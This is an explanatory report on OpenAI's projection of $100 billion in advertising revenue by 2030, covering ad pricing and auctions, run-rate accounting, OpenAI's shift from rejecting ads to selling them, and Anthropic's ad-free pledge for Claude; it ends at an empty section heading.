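# OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030

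## Background: OpenAI's business and how advertising revenue is counted

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, as Axios reported in *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The projection assumes that 2.75 billion people will use OpenAI's products each week by 2030.

Axios got the figures from a source familiar with the investor presentations, not from published accounts. When the story ran in April 2026, OpenAI had been showing ads to ChatGPT users for about two months.

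### Where OpenAI's money comes from

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview and worked out how to charge for it afterwards. According to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, the company first sold subscriptions to consumers who wanted a more capable and reliable product. It then added workplace subscriptions, with charges that rise with use. OpenAI also sells developers access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the models. Developers pay by volume. Advertising is OpenAI's newest source of revenue.

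OpenAI's revenue sources differ greatly in size. In August 2026 Friar told shareholders that revenue from business customers had overtaken revenue from ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Ads were then approaching an annualized run rate of $1 billion, which is what they would bring in over twelve months if their latest revenue held steady. The whole company was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Earning $100 billion from ads alone would be about twice that company-wide rate.

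OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's answers on the free version and on Go, its cheapest subscription, which cost $8 a month in the US when Fortune (2026) reported the plan. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the company shows no ads to subscribers on its Plus, Pro and business plans, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

### Why free users cost money

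A newspaper's website can serve an extra reader for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute each answer afresh. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining inference cost*, puts the cost of that computing, called the inference cost, at under a cent per answer. This adds up across ChatGPT's audience. TechSpot reported that the service had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026, of whom about 50 million, or roughly one in eighteen, paid.

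*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates the cost of serving free users from figures in The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, has a lower estimate of about $2.9 billion for 910 million free users. Either estimate works out to between $3 and $5 per free user per year. The actual cost per user in 2025 was probably a little higher, because there were fewer users for most of that year.

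A few dollars per user is enough to change how profitable OpenAI looks. Fortune (2025) summarized a report that in October 2025 the company was keeping 70 percent of its revenue after the cost of running models for paying users. The Decoder reported an adjusted gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service) of 33 percent for 2025. Free users account for most of the difference. On revenue of about $13.1 billion, a cost of $4.5 billion for paying users leaves a margin of 66 percent, and a further $4 billion for free users lowers it to 35 percent.

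Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who will never subscribe. By August 2026, free users could send unlimited text messages (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT*, 2026). Heavier use raises computing costs, but it also gives OpenAI more answers to put ads under.

### How advertisers pay

An impression is one showing of one ad to one person. OpenAI first sold ads by CPM (cost per mille), the price of a thousand impressions. At a CPM of $25, the figure Rijo uses, each impression brings in 2.5 cents, which would cover the computing for at least two answers. In May 2026 OpenAI added CPC, or cost per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Under CPC the advertiser pays only when someone clicks the ad.

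Most advertisers care about what people do after clicking an ad. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or sign-up, that someone takes after seeing an ad. To count conversions, the advertiser puts tracking code (a pixel) on its website or sends records of them to OpenAI from its own systems.

A platform can charge advertisers for each conversion, a method called cost per action (CPA). OpenAI's help page *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* says the company can direct ads toward people who are likely to buy, but it still bills for clicks or impressions. The Keyword, a site that covers ChatGPT advertising, reported that OpenAI was testing CPA billing with a select group of advertisers, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

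These methods differ in who loses money when an ad fails. An advertiser buying by CPM pays even if everybody ignores the ad. An advertiser buying by CPC pays for visitors who may then leave without spending anything. Under payment per conversion, the platform takes the loss because it has used up its ad space and earned nothing.

However a platform charges for ads, it can restate its income as a price per thousand impressions (CPM). If 1,000 impressions produce five clicks at $4 each, the advertiser pays $20, the same as at a CPM of $20. If only two people click, the platform earns $8. A platform can therefore charge a high price per click and still earn little per ad shown.

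An auction sets the actual price. OpenAI suggests that advertisers buying clicks start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, and these bids compete for the space below an answer. OpenAI calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. "Second-price" means that the winner pays just above the runner-up's bid rather than its own maximum. In an example from The Keyword, an advertiser with a maximum bid of $5 a click pays $3.21 after beating a competitor who bid $3.20. Advertisers can therefore bid what a click is worth to them with little fear of overpaying.

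Because bids are weighted for relevance, the highest bid does not always win. OpenAI's guide gives no formula for the weighting, but the text of the ad, the page it leads to and the subject of the conversation all count. Other online advertising platforms commonly multiply each bid by the chance that the user will click. If one advertiser bids $5 a click and its ad has a 1 percent chance of being clicked, showing the ad is worth 5 cents on average. A rival that bids $3 with a 2 percent chance wins, because showing its ad is worth 6 cents. The rival pays just over $2.50 a click, because the two ads would tie at $2.50.

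In campaigns aimed at conversions, the advertiser sets the most it will bid for a conversion, and OpenAI's system uses the predicted likelihood of a conversion to calculate a bid for the auction. For example, if a shop will bid up to $40 for a sale and one in twenty of its clicks leads to a sale, it should bid about $2 a click.

Prices in such an auction rise when more advertisers compete for the same space and when the platform gets better at predicting who will click or buy. A new platform with an enormous audience can still earn little from it if too few advertisers bid.

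### Stated wants and inferred interests

Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built large advertising businesses on different kinds of information. A search ad responds to a stated want. Someone types "emergency plumber" into Google, and plumbers bid to appear beside the results. A social ad relies on inferred interests: the person scrolling through Instagram has asked for nothing, and Meta guesses from past behavior what might appeal. (Google also infers interests, notably for the ads it places outside search.)

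Search ads and social media ads differ in quantity as well as price. A click from someone who needs a plumber tonight is worth a lot, but a search engine can sell that click only when someone searches for a plumber. A social feed can show an ad every few posts, whatever the user is thinking about.

ChatGPT has some of both. Axios described the case for chatbot ads as being that users say what they want, often in more detail than they would type into a search box. OpenAI matches ads to what users say in the current conversation. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI may also draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings, which is closer to Meta's method.

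In many conversations, though, the user isn't looking to buy anything. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*, an advertising trade article, gives the examples of a user who asks how to structure a resume and might see an ad for Canva, a design tool, and another who asks for recipe ideas and might see one for grocery delivery. These ads are guesses about what the person could want next. They may work, but any sale is likely to come later and is harder to trace to the ad, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can charge the prices of search ads for them.

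### Users, impressions and price

For all of these businesses, a year's advertising revenue is the product of three quantities:

advertising revenue = users × impressions per user × price per impression

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million weekly users, who each get an average of 500 answers a year. The company puts an ad under one in five answers. This is its ad load, the number of ads a user sees in a given amount of use, and it results in 100 impressions per user per year. If advertisers pay a CPM of $20, each impression earns 2 cents. Revenue per user is 100 × $0.02 = $2 a year, and total revenue is 10 million × $2 = $20 million.

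The company could double its revenue by adding another 10 million users like the first 10 million, putting ads under two answers in five, or charging advertisers a CPM of $40. Each change tends to affect the others. Showing more ads may drive users away or lead them to ignore the ads, which lowers what advertisers will pay. New users may live in countries where advertisers pay less.

Revenue per user also depends on which users are counted. If 4 million of the chatbot's weekly users come on any given day, the same $20 million is $5 per daily user instead of $2 per weekly user. Comparisons between companies can easily mislead, since one may count daily users and another weekly or monthly users. OpenAI usually counts weekly users, including subscribers who see no ads, so its ad revenue per weekly user will always be lower than its ad revenue per person who sees ads.

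### Run rate and recognized revenue

On August 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT ads had reached a $1 billion annualized revenue run rate. An annualized run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, whereas recognized revenue is what a company has earned and booked within a stated period, such as calendar 2026. The two can differ widely when a business is growing fast, so the announcement does not mean that OpenAI had earned $1 billion from ChatGPT ads or would do so by December.

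A hypothetical magazine sells its first ads in February and takes in $12 million that month. Its monthly revenue then rises by $12 million every month.

| Month | Revenue in the month | Annualized run rate | Recognized revenue since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $12 million | $144 million | $12 million |
| April | $36 million | $432 million | $72 million |
| June | $60 million | $720 million | $180 million |
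| August | $84 million | $1,008 million | $336 million |
| October | $108 million | $1,296 million | $540 million |
| December | $132 million | $1,584 million | $792 million |

In August the magazine can truthfully announce a run rate of $1 billion, though it has earned only about a third of that so far in the year. Even though its sales keep growing, it finishes the year with $792 million. If sales had stayed at the August level, the total would have been $672 million.

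A run rate also depends on the period used to calculate it. Forlini explains that companies may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own. Fortune calculated that OpenAI averaged $2.7 million a day in August. If OpenAI's best day brought in $3.3 million, multiplying that by 365 would give a run rate of $1.2 billion. The problem is worst for seasonal businesses, such as AdExchanger's example of an ice cream brand that projects its annual revenue from July.

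OpenAI's own figures show the same gap between run rate and annual revenue. Friar gave the company's run rate as $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Audited documents described by the journalist Ed Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show revenue of $3.7 billion and $13.07 billion for those years, less than two-thirds of the run rate each time. The two sets of figures are compatible. Sevilla and colleagues note that OpenAI had its first month above $1 billion in July 2025 and was making about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. Lower revenue in the early months therefore kept the annual total well below the year-end pace.

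Friar called these run rates ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue. The Decoder explains that the term strictly covers income from active subscriptions and contracts. Axios also applied it to the first $100 million from ChatGPT's ad pilot, but an advertiser who buys clicks this month has not promised to buy any next month, so the ad figure is better read as a plain run rate.

Companies also differ in how much of a sale they count. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, OpenAI's rival Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September 2026, news outlets put OpenAI's total run rate at $70 billion, which was an attempt to restate its sales by Anthropic's method. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously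 reported*, corrected the figure to $50 billion. OpenAI told AdExchanger that its $1 billion advertising run rate leaves out the free credits it had given to advertisers.

Axios described the projection's $2.5 billion as revenue for the year 2026. AdExchanger compared the $1 billion run rate with that figure and called it "still shy" of the projection, which if anything understates the gap. If the run rate grew in a straight line, as in the magazine's pattern, a business that started selling ads in February would need a run rate of about $3.2 billion in August and $5 billion in December to book $2.5 billion by the end of the year.

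## OpenAI's move from rejecting ads to selling them, May 2024 to March 2026

Less than two years before investors heard those figures, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads. SmarterX's *Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads.' Now They're Coming to ChatGPT* reports his answer when asked whether OpenAI would ever consider an ad-supported model. Altman credited ads with giving the early internet a business model, but said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service." He called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "a last resort for us."

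The talk took place on May 1, 2024, in Harvard's Memorial Church, where Patrick Chung of the venture capital firm Xfund interviewed Altman. Neither Harvard Magazine (2024) nor *‘That’s the Miracle’*, by the student reporters Josephy and Ravi, mentioned the remark about ads in their coverage at the time. Some later articles get the date wrong. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) puts the talk in October 2024, which makes the reversal look faster than it was. The first ads came 21 months after the talk.

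Altman's objection was about who pays OpenAI. Subscribers pay for useful answers and can cancel if the answers get worse. But a company that depends on advertisers, who pay for attention and sales, can profit from keeping people in the app or nudging them toward a sponsor, whether or not that helps them. At Harvard, Altman preferred that "rich" people keep paying while poorer people use ChatGPT for free. He also said in 2024 that he liked users knowing that advertisers had no influence on their answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*, a collection of his statements on the subject.

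He had not ruled out ads, however. In December 2024, Friar, the finance chief, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was considering them. Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024) reported that she wanted to be "thoughtful about when and where." A company representative told Axios that OpenAI had no current plans for advertising. *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (Abdullahi, 2024) reported that the company had by then hired advertising specialists from Google and Meta.

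### Forecasts of income from free users

By early 2025 OpenAI was forecasting large revenue from free users but had not decided how to earn it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* summarizes internal documents that The Information had seen. The company expected to start making money from free users in 2026 and to take in $25 billion from them in 2029, a fifth of that year's revenue. It was considering ads and affiliate links, which pay a commission when someone follows a link and buys something.

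OpenAI had revised these forecasts by September 2025, according to documents reported by The Information and summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The table compares the two sets. The revenue columns include revenue from free users and some other new products. A negative cash flow means OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it took in.

| Year | Revenue from free users and new products, early 2025 forecast | Same, September 2025 forecast | Cash flow, early 2025 forecast | Same, September 2025 forecast |
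|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion | −$17 billion |
| 2027 | $8 billion | $10 billion | −$20 billion | −$35 billion |
| 2028 | $10 billion | $20 billion | −$11 billion | −$47 billion |
| 2029 | $25 billion | $35 billion | +$12 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2030 | not given | $60 billion | +$41 billion | +$38 billion |

OpenAI now expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, about $80 billion more than before, mainly because of the cost of computing power. It also expected more revenue from free users in every year after 2026. It projected that they would bring in about $110 billion between 2026 and 2030, through shopping commissions or possibly ads. OpenAI expected to keep 80 to 85 percent of that revenue after the cost of serving those users, a margin similar to that of Meta's advertising business.

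These forecasts were still far lower than the $100 billion projection Axios reported in April 2026. OpenAI had originally assumed average revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and $15 in 2030, with a goal of two billion weekly users. Even if all two billion used the free version, $15 each would come to $30 billion a year, less than a third of the later projection.

### A new executive and a narrower objection

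In May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, for the new post of CEO of applications. Fortune (2025) reported that she had helped lead advertising in Facebook's News Feed and later its mobile ads, before running the Facebook app. At Instacart she helped build one of the largest retail advertising businesses outside giants such as Amazon and Walmart, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side* (2025). Axios inferred from her appointment that OpenAI was moving toward ads, though her job also covered products, operations and finance. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade site, reported that she later interviewed candidates to lead a new ads team.

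Altman's statements about ads softened over the same months. In March 2025 he said he still didn't like ads much, and suggested that OpenAI might instead take a fee of about 2 percent when someone bought a product they had found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool. In mid-2025 he said on OpenAI's podcast that he was "not totally against" ads. By October he was praising Instagram's ads, saying they had led him to things he would never have found otherwise, and he thought OpenAI could probably make an ad product that benefited users overall.

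He still ruled out changing ChatGPT's output in favor of whoever paid more, which he said would be a "trust-destroying moment." Ads outside the answer, in a sidebar or footer, might be acceptable, he said in the same remarks, quoted by Barchart. He later said that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for users' relationship with ChatGPT, but that recommending the best hotel and taking the same cut any other hotel would pay was probably fine, Search Engine Journal reported.

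This objection is narrower than the one he made at Harvard. OpenAI can avoid paid influence on answers by keeping ads out of them. But even with ads in a footer, a company paid by advertisers still has reasons to want things its users don't.

### The code red

On December 1, 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a surge of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He postponed work on ads, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on Pulse, a personal assistant. He wanted staff to make the chatbot faster, more reliable and more personal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report.

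The threat came mostly from Google. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 model was received strongly and that the Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but SimilarWeb, a firm that estimates web traffic, estimated that visits to ChatGPT's site fell in November. OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, in late January. According to the article, advertising was one of the major revenue sources that OpenAI had been relying on to break even by 2030. Altman was therefore delaying income the company needed, to protect the audience that its advertising would depend on.

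Altman didn't put it off for long. On December 24, The Information reported that OpenAI was exploring ad formats and that one favored idea was to build ads into ChatGPT's responses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI explores ways to make money from ChatGPT with conversational ads* (2025). The work was at an early stage, but depending on how OpenAI did it, ads in responses could have come close to the paid influence that Altman had said he would hate.

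### The announcement of January 16, 2026

OpenAI announced its ads before the eight weeks were up. Simo wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that tests would begin within weeks for logged-in US adults on the Free and Go tiers, and that the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would stay ad-free. OpenAI brought Go to the US the same day. It had first tried the plan in India in August 2025, for the equivalent of about $4.40 a month.

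Simo set out five principles. Under "mission alignment," OpenAI pursues advertising only to make AI more accessible and to support its mission of ensuring that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Outsiders have no real way to check this statement of motive.

OpenAI promised "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It said it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it would always keep ads separate and clearly labeled. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, had worried most about ads influencing answers. He noticed that in one of OpenAI's mock-ups, a user who asks about visiting Santa Fe sees an ad for holiday cottages with a button for chatting with the company that rents them. Willison presumed that the advertiser could influence the answers in this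 second chat as much as it liked.

The third principle, "conversation privacy," commits OpenAI to keeping chats private from advertisers and never selling users' data to them. OpenAI can still use a chat to choose an ad under this principle, and its system does so. Under "choice and control," users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and OpenAI promises to always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier.

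The last promise was "long-term value." OpenAI said it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. This may be the hardest promise to keep while pursuing a steep revenue target, because OpenAI can show more ads to people who use ChatGPT more.

During the test, the company would also show no ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. Ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Users could dismiss an ad and explain why, or find out why they were seeing it.

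OpenAI was moving before its closest rivals. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, Fortune noted, and in February Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, ad-free. Fortune also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expected ad revenue in the "low billions" of dollars for 2026, consistent with the $2.5 billion that investors later heard.

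### Friar's defence and the critics

Friar defended the decision on January 21 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said OpenAI's mission was AGI for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can ..." and that reaching the wider population required a strong business model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported her remarks.

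Critics attributed the reversal to OpenAI's need for money. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, noted that the company had burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025 and saw its quick turn to a "last resort" as a sign of financial pressure. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, linked the reversal to a $14 billion loss that internal documents projected for 2026. Karsten Weide, an analyst at W Media Research, called OpenAI "desperate for money" in Digiday's *OpenAI has quietly launched its ads manager*.

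OpenAI had promised to spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026), and Altman had spoken of spending about that much over eight years. In a forecast from early 2026, published by The Decoder, the company expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $85 billion in 2028, both far above the September 2025 figures.

Growing losses alone do not explain OpenAI's move into advertising. In early 2025, when OpenAI expected to be generating cash by 2029, its forecast already included revenue from free users starting in 2026. It had decided to make money from these users but had not yet chosen ads as the way to do it. The worsening forecasts probably affected how much revenue it wanted from them, and how soon.

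Friar's argument is also incomplete. Ads can pay for free access, but OpenAI forecasts that it will keep 80 to 85 percent of its free-user revenue after paying to serve those users. Most of the money would therefore go to other things, such as training models and paying staff, or to profit.

### The test that began on February 9

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in the US on February 9, 2026, and explained in a post that day how it chose them (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT first answered an eligible user's question as usual. OpenAI then compared advertisers' ads with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. If several advertisers fitted, OpenAI first showed the one most relevant to the chat. The ad appeared below the answer, set apart from it and labeled as sponsored.

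Users had more controls at launch than the January announcement had described. They could delete their ad data with one tap and stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory (the details ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations). People on the free version could also turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI left open the possibility of relaxing the exclusions, writing that it would "expand responsibly" as its safeguards matured.

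OpenAI gave advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no access to users' chats, memories or personal details. It did not tell them which searches or topics had triggered their ads or which ads had led to sales, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI to charge $60 CPM on ads with a $200k minimum commitment* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. A retailer would have to work out for itself whether the people who clicked on its ad bought anything.

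OpenAI reportedly charged about $60 per thousand impressions (CPM), or 6 cents an impression. The Information compared that to the price of ads during live NFL games and put Meta's average CPM at around $20. An unnamed executive with clients in the test told Digiday that OpenAI probably needed to hold the price steady until the test ended so that it could calibrate its system. The argument for a high price was that ChatGPT users, like search engine users, are often making a decision when they see an ad.

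Reports of the minimum commitment differ because OpenAI made advertisers different offers. It confirmed to the trade magazine Adweek that the minimum was $200,000, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI begins tightly controlled ad test on ChatGPT with US$200,000 minimum buy* (2026). Four clients of Adthena, a search advertising firm, were told the minimum was about $250,000. eMarketer's *ChatGPT $200K minimums for ad beta signals OpenAI’s push to monetize scale* gives a range of $100,000 to $250,000. At $60 per thousand impressions, $200,000 would buy about 3.3 million impressions. OpenAI charged only for the ads it showed, so advertisers did not necessarily spend their full commitment.

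These terms suited large companies with money to experiment. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* reported that OpenAI mostly approached "the biggest of the big" brands directly instead of through agencies, and asked some of them to commit part of their search advertising budgets.

### A $100 million run rate after six weeks

On March 26 an OpenAI spokesperson said that the US test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch. More than 600 advertisers had joined (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). OpenAI also said that people rarely dismissed the ads and that it saw no effect on its own measures of consumer trust. It planned to extend the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

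A run rate of $100 million is about $274,000 a day, or roughly 4.6 million impressions at the full $60 CPM. If OpenAI had earned that much every day from the start, it would have made $11.5 million in six weeks. The real total was almost certainly lower, because the test grew quickly toward the end. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that impressions rose about 600 percent between early and mid-March, according to The Keyword.

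Even $11.5 million works out to only about $19,000 for each of the 600 advertisers, less than a tenth of the $200,000 minimum. Some had probably joined only recently or on easier terms. Others had committed money that OpenAI did not yet have enough ad space to use, which fits what Digiday's executive said about volume being "still limited." In those weeks OpenAI seems to have lacked ad space more than advertisers' money, which is the most encouraging part of the result.

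PPC Land went further and wrote that demand had outpaced "even aggressive internal projections." That claim is hard to reconcile with the forecasts that had become public, all of which put 2026 income from free users or ads at $1 billion or more. A run rate of $100 million was a tenth of the lowest forecast and a twenty-fifth of the $2.5 billion forecast that Axios reported two weeks later.

The test could show that hundreds of companies would try ads in ChatGPT at a price OpenAI set, but not whether they would keep buying them once the novelty wore off. That depended on the sales the ads produced, which OpenAI was not yet measuring for advertisers. The Keyword reported that early performance trailed industry benchmarks. Because the price was fixed, the test also couldn't show what the same space would sell for at auction. eMarketer's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues,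 but doubts remain* reported that OpenAI was extending the test past April and asking advertisers to sign insertion orders, which commit them to dates, terms and spending.

OpenAI pointed out that about 85 percent of users on the Free and Go tiers in the US were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20 percent saw them on a given day. If the true share was close to 20 percent, reaching every eligible user every day at the same price would raise revenue a little more than fourfold, to about $425 million a year. That overstates what was possible, since many users don't open ChatGPT every day and many conversations don't relate to anything an advertiser sells. It would also be only a sixth of the 2026 target. The rest would have to come from other countries, more ads per person or higher prices, but by the end of April agency executives were telling Marketing Brew (2026) that the CPM could be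 as low as $15.

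## Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads, February 2026

Five days before OpenAI showed its first ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. The same day, it launched a Super Bowl advertising campaign based on the promise. Much of the public argument that followed was about whether the commercials were fair. Anthropic's written case against ads is more relevant to a $100 billion target, because it concerns what happens to a company's advertising rules once it has revenue goals to meet.

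### What Anthropic ruled out and what it allowed

Anthropic made the promise in *Claude is a space to think*, a post from February 4, 2026. It said that users would not see sponsored links next to their conversations with Claude. It also said that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses, which would not contain product placements that users did not ask for. Anthropic made no exception for the free version.

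Anthropic's policy differs from OpenAI's mainly in its ban on adjacent links. OpenAI had also promised to keep advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers, but it puts labeled ads underneath them.

Anthropic still allows commerce in Claude. It wants Claude to help people find and compare products, and to handle entire purchases and bookings on a user's behalf, which it calls agentic commerce. Users can also connect outside tools, such as Canva, and work with them inside Claude. Anthropic's condition is that the user, not an advertiser, starts any interaction with a business.

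The post leaves open whether Anthropic could take a commission when Claude buys something. A commission would give the company a stake in the sale even if the user had started the conversation. Altman had suggested a commission of about 2 percent for ChatGPT as an alternative to ads.

Anthropic also left itself room to change the policy. It wrote that "should we need to revisit this approach," it would be transparent about its reasons.

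### The case against ads in a chatbot

Anthropic argued that chatbots differ from search engines, whose users expect sponsored results among the ordinary ones and learn to filter them. Chatbot conversations are open-ended, it said, and people reveal more in them than in search queries. Its own analysis of Claude conversations found that "an appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, though it gave no percentage. Many others involved software engineering or difficult problems, where Anthropic thought an ad would feel out of place.

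It then gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom, while one that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. The two aims are often compatible, since a person who sleeps badly may need a new mattress. When they aren't, the user can't easily tell which one led to the recommendation.

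The example doesn't fit OpenAI's product very well. OpenAI had said it would keep ads away from health topics, so a conversation about insomnia might carry no ad. It had also promised that ads would not affect answers on any topic.

Anthropic anticipated this reply, arguing that even ads in a separate part of the chat window would give a company reason to maximize how long people spend with the assistant and how often they come back. The most useful conversation may be a short one. If the person with insomnia gets a good answer in a single reply, ChatGPT has one place to put an ad, compared with ten if the conversation takes ten replies. OpenAI would earn more from the longer conversation even if every reply were honest and free of any advertiser's influence.

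The last step in Anthropic's argument is that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as companies build them into revenue targets and product development, until once-clear boundaries blur. The argument depends most on this step because OpenAI's rules at launch were fairly strict, but Anthropic supported it only by referring generally to the history of ad-supported products.

OpenAI's own record offers some support. Altman went from calling ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" to accepting them in a footer before the company had sold any, and OpenAI said at launch that it might relax its exclusions. But Altman still objected to paid influence on answers, so the record does not show a general tendency to abandon every limit.

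Anthropic also warned that an ad-based AI system could have unintended effects, because developers don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into particular behavior. This concern applies most directly if ad revenue influences how a company trains its model. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for helpfulness, but outsiders can't inspect its training to check.

Anthropic conceded that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions."

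### The Super Bowl commercials

Anthropic made four commercials with the advertising agency Mother, under the campaign title "A Time and a Place," PPC Land reported. They carried the headlines "Deception," "Betrayal," "Treachery" and "Violation," according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, and all ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

Two of the four ads were scheduled for the Super Bowl broadcast on February 8. "How Do I Communicate With My Mom?" had a slot in the half hour before kickoff, and "Can I Get a Six-Pack Quickly?" ran in the first quarter. Anthropic expected them to reach about 120 million viewers. In the second ad, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get visible abs. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asking for personal details to put together a workout plan. Then, in the same friendly voice, he recommends insoles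 that make the wearer taller and offers a discount code.

The commercials don't name OpenAI or ChatGPT. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on *Good Morning America* that the campaign wasn't about OpenAI or any company other than Anthropic. This is hard to believe, given that OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks before the commercials came out.

Marketing commentators mostly admired the campaign. In *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Galloway, a marketing professor, argued that it worked because people confide in chatbots. He called therapy the top use of AI and imagined a chatbot responding to signs of depression by suggesting an antidepressant. OpenAI's rules didn't allow this, since they barred ads from answers and from conversations about mental health. Galloway may still be right about the commercial's appeal,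 because viewers who hadn't read the rules would have found the scene plausible.

### Altman's reply

Altman responded on the evening of February 4, after Anthropic had released the commercials but before the game. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints his statement in full. He said the commercials were funny and made him laugh, but he called them "clearly dishonest." He wrote that OpenAI's most important principle for ads was that it wouldn't do what the commercials showed: "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that."

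He was right about the format. The trainer makes his sales pitch as part of his answer, which OpenAI had ruled out on January 16. A viewer who knew nothing else about OpenAI's plan would have misunderstood it. But six weeks before Anthropic's ad, The Information had reported that building ads into ChatGPT's responses was one of the ideas OpenAI favored.

Altman did not respond to the argument that a company selling ads will want longer conversations and, in time, looser rules. Showing that OpenAI puts its ads below the answer does not address this argument, which applies to those ads too. OpenAI's January principles do address the concern about longer conversations by promising not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but Altman didn't mention that promise.

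He focused more on access, writing that OpenAI wanted to bring AI to billions of people who couldn't pay for subscriptions, whereas Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people." He claimed that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States, which gave OpenAI "a differently-shaped problem." He also accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI, and now to tell other companies what their business models could be.

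Altman didn't mention in his remark about rich people that Claude has a free version too. Anthropic had said in its post that it would keep investing in smaller models to keep that version good, and might add cheaper subscriptions and regional pricing. It also pointed to discounts for nonprofits and training for educators in more than 60 countries. Altman still had the stronger argument on access, because none of this comes close to serving hundreds of millions of people for free every week, and Anthropic did not explain how it would pay for that without ads if it had to.

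### A resignation at OpenAI

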